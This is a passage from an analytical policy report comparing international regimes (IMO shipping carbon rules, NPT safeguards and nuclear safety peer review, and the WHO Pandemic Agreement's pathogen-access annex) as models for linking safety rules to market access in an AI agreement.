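Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, went further towards separation. According to *IMO* (2026) in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a Greek business newspaper, she raised the possibility of temporarily setting aside the economic part so that talks on the technical rules could continue. But she also warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Shah's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*.

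Most states that spoke in the November working group still supported two standards, a central fund, and rewards for clean fuels, according to a University College London summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). IMO's environment committee then met from 30 November without voting on adoption. The chair of IMO's work on greenhouse gas emissions proposed the outline of a weaker package. The table compares this package with the original framework and the American position.

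| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 | US position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets | Two, stricter each year | One at first, splitting into two at an unspecified date | One, reviewed by 2035 |
| Ships that miss them | Pay fees or use credits | May also invest in clean shipping projects | No carbon tax |
| IMO fund | Yes | Companies could invest instead of paying into a fund | No |
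| Start | 2027, with targets from 2028 | 2029 at the earliest, with compliance by 2030 | 2029 acceptable |

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported on 3 December that the closing plenary had approved the outline, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, wrote the same day that the outcome still needed approval that Friday. In either case, the outline is a non-binding basis for more talks in April 2027, and the original framework technically remains available. Any substantial change must circulate for six months before adoption, as IMO's secretary-general explained in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026).

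Removing the payments would meet the main American objection, but the remaining rule would not be a neutral technical one. The fees are also the penalty for missing the fuel standards, so a rule without them would need another sanction, such as detention. The choice of approved fuels also has commercial effects. The United States, the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, wants that fuel to count towards compliance. It seems to object more to who would collect the fund's money than to the cost, which Zaritsky and Patrick put at about $15 per American a year by 2030.

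Separation would also lose support among Pacific island states, which had wanted a levy on all shipping emissions and already regarded the framework as a compromise. A fuel standard on its own would raise their import costs without the promised help, so they resemble State C in Case 2, which signs the package but rejects the technical layer alone. Tonga has already objected to parts of the December outline.

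The dispute has not stopped IMO's other work. The same December meeting had efficiency ratings and engine certification on its agenda, and SOLAS and the existing pollution rules still apply. Without a global charge on emissions, some ships face regional ones. Since 2024 the EU has made large ships that call at its ports pay for emissions under its carbon market, including half of those from voyages that start or end outside the EU. The United States wants the EU to promise to drop this charge if IMO adopts a global measure. The EU has been reluctant to agree, and it can keep charging ships that call at its ports while the talks continue.

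## Nuclear power: safeguards tied to access, safety left to peer review

Governments have two sets of international rules for civil nuclear power. One is meant to stop states from turning civil material into weapons, and it makes inspection a condition of trade. The other deals with reactor accidents and is not tied to trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the UN system that promotes nuclear energy and checks that it stays peaceful, works on both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that proposals for AI often use the IAEA as a model.

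### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to negotiate on disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA *safeguards* on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. Article III also forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. This export rule applies even when the buyer is outside the treaty. The Zangger Committee (2026), a group of exporting states that interprets the rule, considers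 it vital to keeping exports in peaceful use.

In return, Article IV preserves these states' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (paragraph 1) and commits all parties to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with special attention to developing countries (paragraph 2).

The article names no technology, quantity or supplier. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) describes this omission as deliberate. Several countries proposed amendments that would have guaranteed fuel-cycle technology or obliged others to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States made clear that the article's promise would not override its export controls.

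The treaty therefore defines its technical obligations precisely but access only vaguely. No provision lets a state suspend safeguards when suppliers refuse to sell to it. Its only formal option is to withdraw from the whole treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

### How safeguards work

A state first gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the designs of its facilities. Operators record everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors then check the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. For each facility they calculate

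unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. It should have 205 kg. If inspectors find 204 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

This method works less well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Seals and cameras reduce the problem, but it is one reason suppliers hesitate to sell some technologies even to states that accept inspection.

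The original safeguards also concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA therefore adopted a model *additional protocol*, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. About 140 states have brought one into force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it.

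### Suppliers write their own rules

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws.

Article III requires safeguards only on the material involved in an export. Since 1992 the group's guidelines have required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including whatever they produce themselves. The guidelines also cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. They impose stricter conditions on two technologies that can produce bomb material: uranium enrichment and *reprocessing*, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

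The United States adds its own conditions through *123 agreements*, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them before any major nuclear export. A partner must normally accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It also needs American consent to reprocess US-supplied fuel or pass it to another country. The United States can demand its exports back if the partner tests a nuclear device. Congress can block an agreement, and must vote to approve one that departs from the standard terms.

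These agreements are the bilateral fallback for nuclear power, and their terms differ widely.

| | Japan (1988) | India (2008) | United Arab Emirates (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the NPT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | All nuclear material | Facilities India lists as civilian | All nuclear material |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Does both, with advance US consent to reprocess | US consent to reprocess at a dedicated plant under safeguards | Gives up both |

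The Emirates secured the right to ask to renegotiate if the United States offers another Middle Eastern state better terms.

### The exception for India

India never joined the NPT and refused to put its weapons facilities under inspection, so the 1992 guidelines barred members of the suppliers' group from selling it reactors and fuel. By the mid-2000s, India was short of uranium, and the United States wanted it as a strategic partner.

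The two governments announced a deal in July 2005. It took three more years and several steps to complete:

1. India divided its nuclear programme into civilian and military parts, and offered to put 14 of 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already covered or due to be.
2. In 2006 Congress allowed an exception to the usual rule on full safeguards.
3. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities on 1 August 2008.
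4. The suppliers' group granted India an exception on 6 September. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter terms, and India had to repeat its promise not to conduct further tests.
5. Congress approved the 123 agreement, and the two governments signed it on 10 October.

Supporters could point to eight more reactors under inspection, though the remaining eight stayed closed to inspectors. Critics answered that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons.

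India gained from the deal without accepting the treaty's main obligation. For more than thirty years, restricted access had not persuaded it to give up its weapons. The suppliers then relaxed their conditions for India, although states such as Brazil and South Africa had accepted full safeguards and renounced nuclear weapons to gain similar access. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, another state outside the treaty, and said they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the suppliers' group.

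The exception helped American exporters less than they had hoped. Russia kept building reactors in India, and Kazakhstan and Canada sold India uranium. By 2025 no American company had built a reactor there under the agreement, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

### Does Article IV cover enrichment?

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, while weapons normally use about 90%. For every atom of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms. Enriching it to 5% removes about 120 of them, leaving only about 19. By engineers' usual measure, a plant that makes 5% fuel has already done about two-thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

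Iran claims that Article IV of the NPT covers enrichment. In a March 2026 working paper, Iran called the right to nuclear energy "not merely a privilege" and rejected any conditions on it (quoted in Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*). The Non-Aligned states, a large group of mainly developing countries, also claim a sovereign right to choose their own fuel-cycle policies. Pandey concludes that the treaty neither specifically recognises a right to enrich nor prohibits enrichment.

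Goodman, who spent 30 years at the US State Department, partly agrees. The treaty generally permits enrichment for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and American officials told other governments so in the 1960s. But he argues that a state that hides nuclear activities loses the presumption of peaceful use. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had hidden such activities. He also finds that other states have no duty to supply the technology.

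The history of the negotiations supports Goodman on supply. It is less clear on whether other states may press a government that complies with safeguards to stop enriching uranium. Governments have settled that question through bargaining. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran could enrich uranium but agreed to a 3.67% limit in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%.

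Pandey cites a 2025 IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

### The treaty after its 2026 conference

The parties review the NPT about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that ended without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

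On the last day of the review conference, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving future reviews as a separate decision. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that Japan supported this, but China rejected taking one part out of a package. Russia also objected, so the procedural reform could not be separated from the dispute over Iran.

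Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since single regional disputes also caused the failures in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) doubts that removing the Iran dispute would have been enough for the 2026 conference to succeed, because the delegates were also divided over Ukraine and North Korea. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

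The conference's failure to reach agreement did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the parties will meet again in 2031. The more serious problem was that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported in May. Safeguards were still binding on Iran, but inspectors could not verify the material that caused the most concern.

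### Reactor safety without inspections or sanctions

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across Europe, but governments still regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994, therefore sets general duties instead of detailed engineering standards. Each party must assess the safety of its plants, prepare for emergencies and have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. If a party cannot make a plant safe enough, it must plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible.

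The convention took effect in October 1996 and now has more than 90 parties. It gives them no right to buy reactors, fuel or technology. They check one another's work through peer review:

1. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, normally every three years.
2. Other parties read the report and send written questions.
3. Officials from each country present the report and answer questions at a meeting in Vienna.
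4. The meeting identifies good practices and remaining problems, and the country reports on its progress next time.

The peer review discussions are confidential, and other parties cannot inspect a plant or impose a penalty. The IAEA sends expert teams to plants and regulators, but only when a government invites them.

Keeping safety separate from safeguards allowed the Convention on Nuclear Safety to cover states that had rejected the NPT. India and Pakistan are both parties, so they answer questions from other governments about the safety of their power reactors. Neither would have joined if membership had required giving up nuclear weapons.

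Peer review did not prevent a serious failure in Japan. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires regulation to be separate from promotion. Japan went through several reviews under the convention, and in 2007 a visiting IAEA team judged the regulator effectively independent. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan created a separate regulator the following year.

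Some of the strongest pressure on unsafe plants came from outside the convention. The European Union made the closure of eight old Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia a condition of membership, and helped pay for the closures. Lithuania closed its last reactor at the end of 2009, even though the plant supplied most of the country's electricity. This was participation linkage, and EU membership was a much larger reward than any nuclear supplier could have offered.

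### The design rule after Fukushima

In 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a rule to the convention's article on design. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated land outside the plant for a long time. Owners of existing plants would have to identify and make improvements guided by the same aim.

The second part was more expensive because more than 400 reactors were already operating. The United States, which had about a hundred of them, led the opposition to the amendment, and Russia also opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would be slow and uneven. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and would then have bound only those that ratified it, so different parties could have been under different rules for years.

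A diplomatic conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 to consider the proposed amendment. Instead of adopting it, the parties unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration's aims for new plants are similar to the amendment's. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

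The declaration applied to every party immediately, and governments now report on it in the peer reviews. But a plant owner can reject an expensive improvement as impracticable, and the national regulator decides whether that is true. The EU, a smaller group, had gone further than the general convention could by putting a similar aim into binding law for its members in 2014.

The United States opposed a technical rule because of its legal and financial consequences, not because of access. A separate safety treaty had not removed those consequences.

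### Did the link buy stronger verification?

| | NPT safeguards | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main check | IAEA inspectors visit sites | Other governments review reports |
| Consent to visits | Required in advance by the safeguards agreement | Given for each visit |
| Response to a breach | The IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council | Questions and criticism |
| Effect on trade | No safeguards, no nuclear exports | None |

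Safeguards are clearly stronger than safety rules, and states had to accept them to import reactors. Some evidence suggests that tougher export terms persuaded states that had held out. Germany, a major supplier, announced in 1990 that it would require full safeguards, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to them in December 1991.

But the two countries had also returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry, which gave them their own reasons to accept inspection. The dangers also differ, because a hidden bomb programme threatens other states directly, so governments want proof that their neighbours don't have one. The major powers would probably have demanded inspections even if no state had wanted to buy a reactor. The wide use of the additional protocol supports this view, since most states that adopted it did not need it to buy ordinary reactors.

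The link between safeguards and access probably did most to bring in governments that wanted nuclear power and had little interest in weapons. It did not bring in India, Israel or Pakistan, and it did not stop Iraq from cheating. It had the same weakness against Iran as aviation bans had against Russia, because years of sanctions had left Iran with little nuclear trade to lose.

### The grievance and the suppliers' reply

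The link also produced a lasting complaint. Pandey argues that states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the bargain, while wealthy countries with advanced technology have a broader right to use it than others do. In a working paper for the 2026 conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties asked exporters to stop restricting transfers to states that had accepted comprehensive safeguards.

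These states have a reasonable case. They accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, which was the condition written into the treaty. The suppliers then added further conditions through a group that most of these states did not belong to, and waived the group's main condition for a state that had never joined the treaty. The treaty did not promise any particular technology, but a government could reasonably have expected more from the "fullest possible exchange" than a right to negotiate.

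Goodman answers that there is little empirical evidence that export controls have denied states the benefits of nuclear energy. The number of countries with nuclear power rose from six in 1968 to 31. The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance grew from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than prices, population and new members can explain. Suppliers also argue that controls make trade easier because they can be more confident that buyers won't misuse what they get.

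Assistance has grown, but $156 million shared among about 150 countries is only around $1 million each. Much of it goes to uses such as cancer treatment and pest control. The figures show that the treaty has not stopped civil nuclear cooperation, but they don't address the objection of states that are refused enrichment or reprocessing technology while others use it.

Suppliers have tried to meet that objection with guaranteed fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights. The IAEA later set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that does not require countries to give up either technology. It has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, but no state is known to have used it, perhaps because existing suppliers have been reliable enough. A fuel bank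 cannot satisfy a government that wants the technology for independence or prestige.

The grievance has made verification harder to improve. Brazil and Egypt have refused an additional protocol. Brazil wants to protect its enrichment technology and says the nuclear-weapon states should disarm before others accept more inspection. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. These complaints concern disarmament at least as much as exports, so better access alone would not resolve them.

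BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that governments increasingly treat the NPT's obligations as separate, and that this weakens the treaty's legitimacy but not its legal force. The dispute also affected the 2026 drafts on verification. According to the blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), which reproduces the drafts, the first version described the combination of safeguards and an additional protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had both. Later versions dropped that phrase but kept the statement that joining the protocol was voluntary.

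## The WHO Pandemic Agreement: an access annex that holds up the treaty

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic treaty on 20 May 2025, but no state can sign it until members agree on an annex. The annex covers access to dangerous pathogens and to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make from them. Members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and now have until May 2027.

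A company needs a sample of a new pathogen, or its genetic sequence, to develop a vaccine. The country where an outbreak starts usually has both first. If it has no vaccine industry, it may hand them over and then wait behind richer customers for the vaccine. Many developing countries therefore want a guaranteed supply of vaccines before they promise to share samples and sequences. Richer countries want these as quickly as possible, because delay lets the disease spread.

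Pathogen sharing belongs partly to the technical layer and partly to the access layer. Laboratories abroad use a sample to track the disease and design tests, which makes everyone safer, but companies also use it to develop commercial products.

### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

Since the 1950s, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without asking for anything in return. The network passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. By the end of 2006, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain and doubted that Indonesians would get enough doses in a pandemic.

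In early 2007 Indonesia announced it would stop sending H5N1 samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed that a state has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. The United States and others replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting outbreaks, did not settle the argument, because they required governments to share information but did not clearly mention samples.

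The refusal led to four years of talks and, in May 2011, to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Laboratories in the network still share viruses freely with one another. A manufacturer outside the network must sign a contract with WHO before it gets a sample, and it chooses its commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve that share for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay $28 million a year, about half of the network's annual running costs when the framework began.

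The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding. They now promise WHO more than 400 million doses of vaccine in a future influenza pandemic. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let the doses leave the countries that make them.

The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its contracts depend on physical samples. COVID-19 exposed both limits. In January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine without a sample, using a sequence that Chinese scientists had published online. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. WHO members began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement that December.

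### The articles that create the lock

After more than three years of talks, a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. In the version from WHO (2025), four provisions determine when it can take effect:

- Article 12.2 leaves the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to an annex, and requires all parts of the system to start at the same time.
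- Article 31.2 opens the Agreement for signature only after the Assembly has adopted this annex.
- Article 33 brings the Agreement into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.
- Article 28 makes annexes an integral part of the Agreement, so a state cannot join the Agreement and decline the annex.

Article 29 also allows optional protocols. If the negotiators had left pathogen access to a protocol, governments could have started signing the rest of the agreement in 2025. Instead, they chose the arrangement described in the first section, which lets any group able to block the annex also block the main text.

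Article 12.6 already sets the most valuable benefit. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. At least 10% of production must be donated, and the rest of the 20% is for sale to WHO at affordable prices. But the annex must still define a "participating manufacturer", and these percentages will have little effect if few companies have a reason to take part.

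### The missed deadline

The Assembly gave a working group one year to write the annex. The group did not finish in time, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that the decision expressly added the development of binding contracts with WHO to the group's task. That made it harder to rely on voluntary promises. The Assembly could have held a special session at the end of 2026 to adopt an early agreement, but negotiators thought this unlikely.

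The group's ninth meeting, from 2 to 13 November, did not produce an annex either. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of significant progress on access and benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments reaffirmed the May 2027 target. Three more sessions will follow in January, February and March.

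Ratification will take more time. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029.

### Contracts, anonymous users and guaranteed shares

The Africa Group and the European Union have each proposed a model. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample and its sequences. They differ on who controls the material and when a user's obligations begin. The table also includes other countries' positions during the talks.

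| | Africa Group and other developing countries | EU and other developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Standard contracts signed before access | Terms that vary with the user and purpose |
| Samples and raw data | Countries of origin keep control through a decentralised network | Existing laboratories and databases follow common rules |
| Use of sequence data | Identified users accept obligations | Some countries want anonymous access |
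| Benefits before a pandemic | Firm commitments during earlier emergencies | Some countries want access without such commitments |
| Reporting a new pathogen | After a national risk assessment | Within 24 hours of identification |

More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that most regional groups called for contracts at the eighth meeting in September 2026. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of mainly developing countries, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

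The EU's own model has binding contracts, so Buder's account of its position is more precise than Cullinan's, which describes the EU as opposed to such contracts. The EU objects to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, whatever the purpose. A university team comparing sequences may never make a product, and a small company might avoid the system if it had to promise vaccine doses before knowing whether it had a vaccine. This is a fair objection to a single contract for everyone, but a weaker one to a contract whose main duties begin only when a company sells something.

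Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to be able to obtain pathogen sequences anonymously. Scientists value open databases because they can download thousands of sequences without asking permission. But if users accept the terms by ticking a box and never give a name, WHO won't know who has agreed to the contract. Article 12.3 does not resolve this, since it calls for both traceability and open access to data.

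Registration would help WHO find users, though it would not stop someone from passing a sequence on. WHO would also need a way to show that a product came from a particular sequence, which is difficult when a developer has combined data from many sources.

**Guaranteed shares.** The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. For WHO's lower alert level, the public health emergency of international concern, Article 12.7 requires the annex to include "options" for access to products but sets no percentage. WHO declared this lower-level emergency for mpox in 2024, when a new strain was spreading in central Africa.

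Developing countries want firmer promises for these emergencies and for early outbreaks, when a limited supply of vaccine might still stop the disease. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some developed countries wanted access to the pathogens involved without committing to supply products at that stage. Ramakrishnan works for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, and quotes mostly unnamed delegates, but he gives the disputed wording and describes where the two sides had moved closer.

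By September, countries had broadly agreed on what a country should do after it detects a pathogen: assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material available through approved bodies and attach identifiers. They had not agreed to make these steps legally required. Some countries also resisted the 24-hour deadline because a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

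### The Health Regulations went ahead without the annex

WHO members had already amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The Regulations bind 196 states and require them to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The amendments created an alert level called "pandemic emergency" and required each state to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also set up a committee on implementation and a mechanism to help countries find funding.

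These amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Under WHO's constitution, new regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, much like the tacit acceptance used in shipping treaties. A state that rejects an amendment stays under the earlier version and cannot delay the amendment for other states.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, calling them a threat to national sovereignty. Israel and Italy also rejected them. Austria objected because its parliament needed time to approve them. The US rejection matters most because many of the largest vaccine developers are American.

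WHO members used the amendments to strengthen the rules on reporting and preparedness while they still disagreed about vaccines. Agreement was easier because the amendments contain only general provisions for WHO and governments to improve access to health products, and governments could argue about fixed shares and contracts in a separate negotiation.

WHO's director-general can therefore declare a pandemic emergency now, but the declaration would not trigger the 20% share, which exists only in the unsigned Agreement.

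### American deals for specimens

The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is not part of the annex talks. It has been seeking pathogen samples through bilateral agreements, mostly with countries that depend on its health aid. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes them as 2026 to 2030 plans under which American aid falls and partner governments spend more of their own money. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that around two dozen African countries had signed one by October.

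A draft specimen agreement that circulated in late 2025 would have lasted 25 years, five times as long as the aid. In August 2026, Malawi signed an agreement to share samples and sequence data rapidly. *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears* (Mwale, 2026) reports that the health ministry promised not to send any data without authorisation. *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) compiles the specimen clauses from the public agreements with a few African countries. KFF found texts for only a limited number of countries, so nobody outside the governments can give a full count.

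The amount of money involved makes the deals hard to refuse. American funding over five years ranges from $124 million for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria in the seven agreements covered by allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*. Some countries have still resisted. Zimba reports that Zambia was preparing to sign a revised deal without the clauses on specimens and patient data. According to Musenze, in *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*, Kenya's High Court suspended the transfer of sensitive health data while it considered a challenge. The order covered patient data, not pathogen samples.

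These deals could weaken developing countries' position in the annex talks in Geneva. The US government can't force American companies to accept an annex it has no part in, so WHO would have to attract them with pathogens they cannot easily get elsewhere. If Washington already receives the samples and may pass them on, the companies have less reason to sign. The annex would not automatically override these deals, because Article 24.3 of the Pandemic Agreement leaves states' obligations under other agreements intact. After Bermuda, governments with workable bilateral air deals had less need of a general agreement on routes, and the same could happen with pathogens.

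There is no good evidence so far that it has. In September 2026 the African states were still negotiating as a group and insisting on legal certainty about benefits, although many had already signed deals with the United States. Samples from two dozen countries cannot replace a worldwide system, because the next dangerous pathogen may appear in a country with no deal. The greater risk will probably come later, when WHO asks companies to sign contracts.

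### Is the lock worth its cost?

A country loses its bargaining power when it publishes a pathogen's sequence, because anyone can then copy the data and it cannot be recalled. The vaccine arrives months later, so a promise to negotiate benefits afterwards is worth little. Ramakrishnan quotes a developing-country delegate as saying that without access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials".

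The Cali Fund, a UN fund that collects payments from companies using genetic data from plants, animals and microbes, gives some idea of what happens when companies get access first and pay voluntarily. Governments launched it in 2025 and expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. The fund is new, and governments have postponed decisions on its rules until 2028, so some companies may be waiting to see what they owe. But no large pharmaceutical company had paid anything, and the data stayed freely available.

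This is a strong argument for Article 12.2, which makes access and benefits start together, but a weaker one for Article 31.2, which delays everything else. The duty to share pathogens will be in the annex, and the main text does not require any state to send samples abroad. If the Agreement had entered into force without the annex, developing countries could have kept withholding samples until they got acceptable contracts, as Indonesia did in 2007.

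Defenders of the wider lock can answer that richer countries also benefit from the main text. Article 4 requires national plans for detecting outbreaks, preventing the spread of diseases from animals to people, and keeping laboratories safe. Much of the expense would fall on countries with weak health systems. Once those countries had accepted these duties, richer governments might have less reason to settle the annex quickly. For a poor country, as for State C in Case 2, the preparedness rules alone could bring more expense than benefit.

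Despite this pressure, governments still had no annex 18 months after adopting the Agreement. The amended Health Regulations may be one reason, because they already give richer countries much of the reporting and preparedness they wanted. Those countries therefore lose less from delaying the Agreement than they would have in 2007.

The delay also holds up provisions that developing countries asked for. Article 11 promotes the transfer of vaccine technology, and Article 13 sets up a network to deliver medical supplies. Neither depends on who owns a virus. Other duties on hold include regular checks of each country's preparedness under Article 6 and faster approval of emergency vaccines under Article 8.

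Many of these duties are weak. Governments must act only "subject to the availability of resources" or "as appropriate", and the body that reviews their progress cannot punish them. The Assembly has also urged states to start acting voluntarily, so a willing government can carry out most of these duties now. Holding up the treaty until the annex is agreed therefore probably does less harm than a similar delay to aviation's technical rules would have done in 1944.

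The harm would be much greater if a pandemic began before the Agreement took effect. Governments would then have only the Assembly's request for voluntary measures, and WHO would have no contracts for a share of the vaccines unless the disease was influenza. Without Article 31.2, the duties on surveillance, laboratories and emergency approvals could have taken effect sooner, while Article 12.2 still protected the exchange of pathogens for vaccines. The vaccine contracts would have had to wait for the annex either way.

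## Proposals for an AI agreement and where each puts access

Few proposals for an AI agreement follow the Chicago pattern, which makes safety rules binding and leaves access to other deals. Most tie safety to access, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Some would cut trade with states that regulate AI badly, and others would offer chips or models to states that accept safety rules. Proposals that set access aside mostly involve smaller commitments, such as exchanges between experts or a duty to report accidents.

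### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether a state's regulation of AI meets international standards. This approach, called *jurisdictional certification*, leaves the approval of individual companies and models to national regulators. The plan covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues think military agreements would take longer and that civilian rules could serve as a trial for them.

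The system would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each member puts the standards into national law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The organisation checks the law and its enforcement, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those states.

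National regulators deal with the companies because states with leading developers don't want foreign inspectors to learn their secrets. National regulators can also respond to a violation faster than an international body could. A state without enough experts of its own could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

ICAO's audits also examine regulators, but ICAO lets each government decide how to respond to a bad result. Under this plan, members would all act on a single decision. The plan resembles the FAA's rating of foreign regulators, except that every member would apply the same rating at once.

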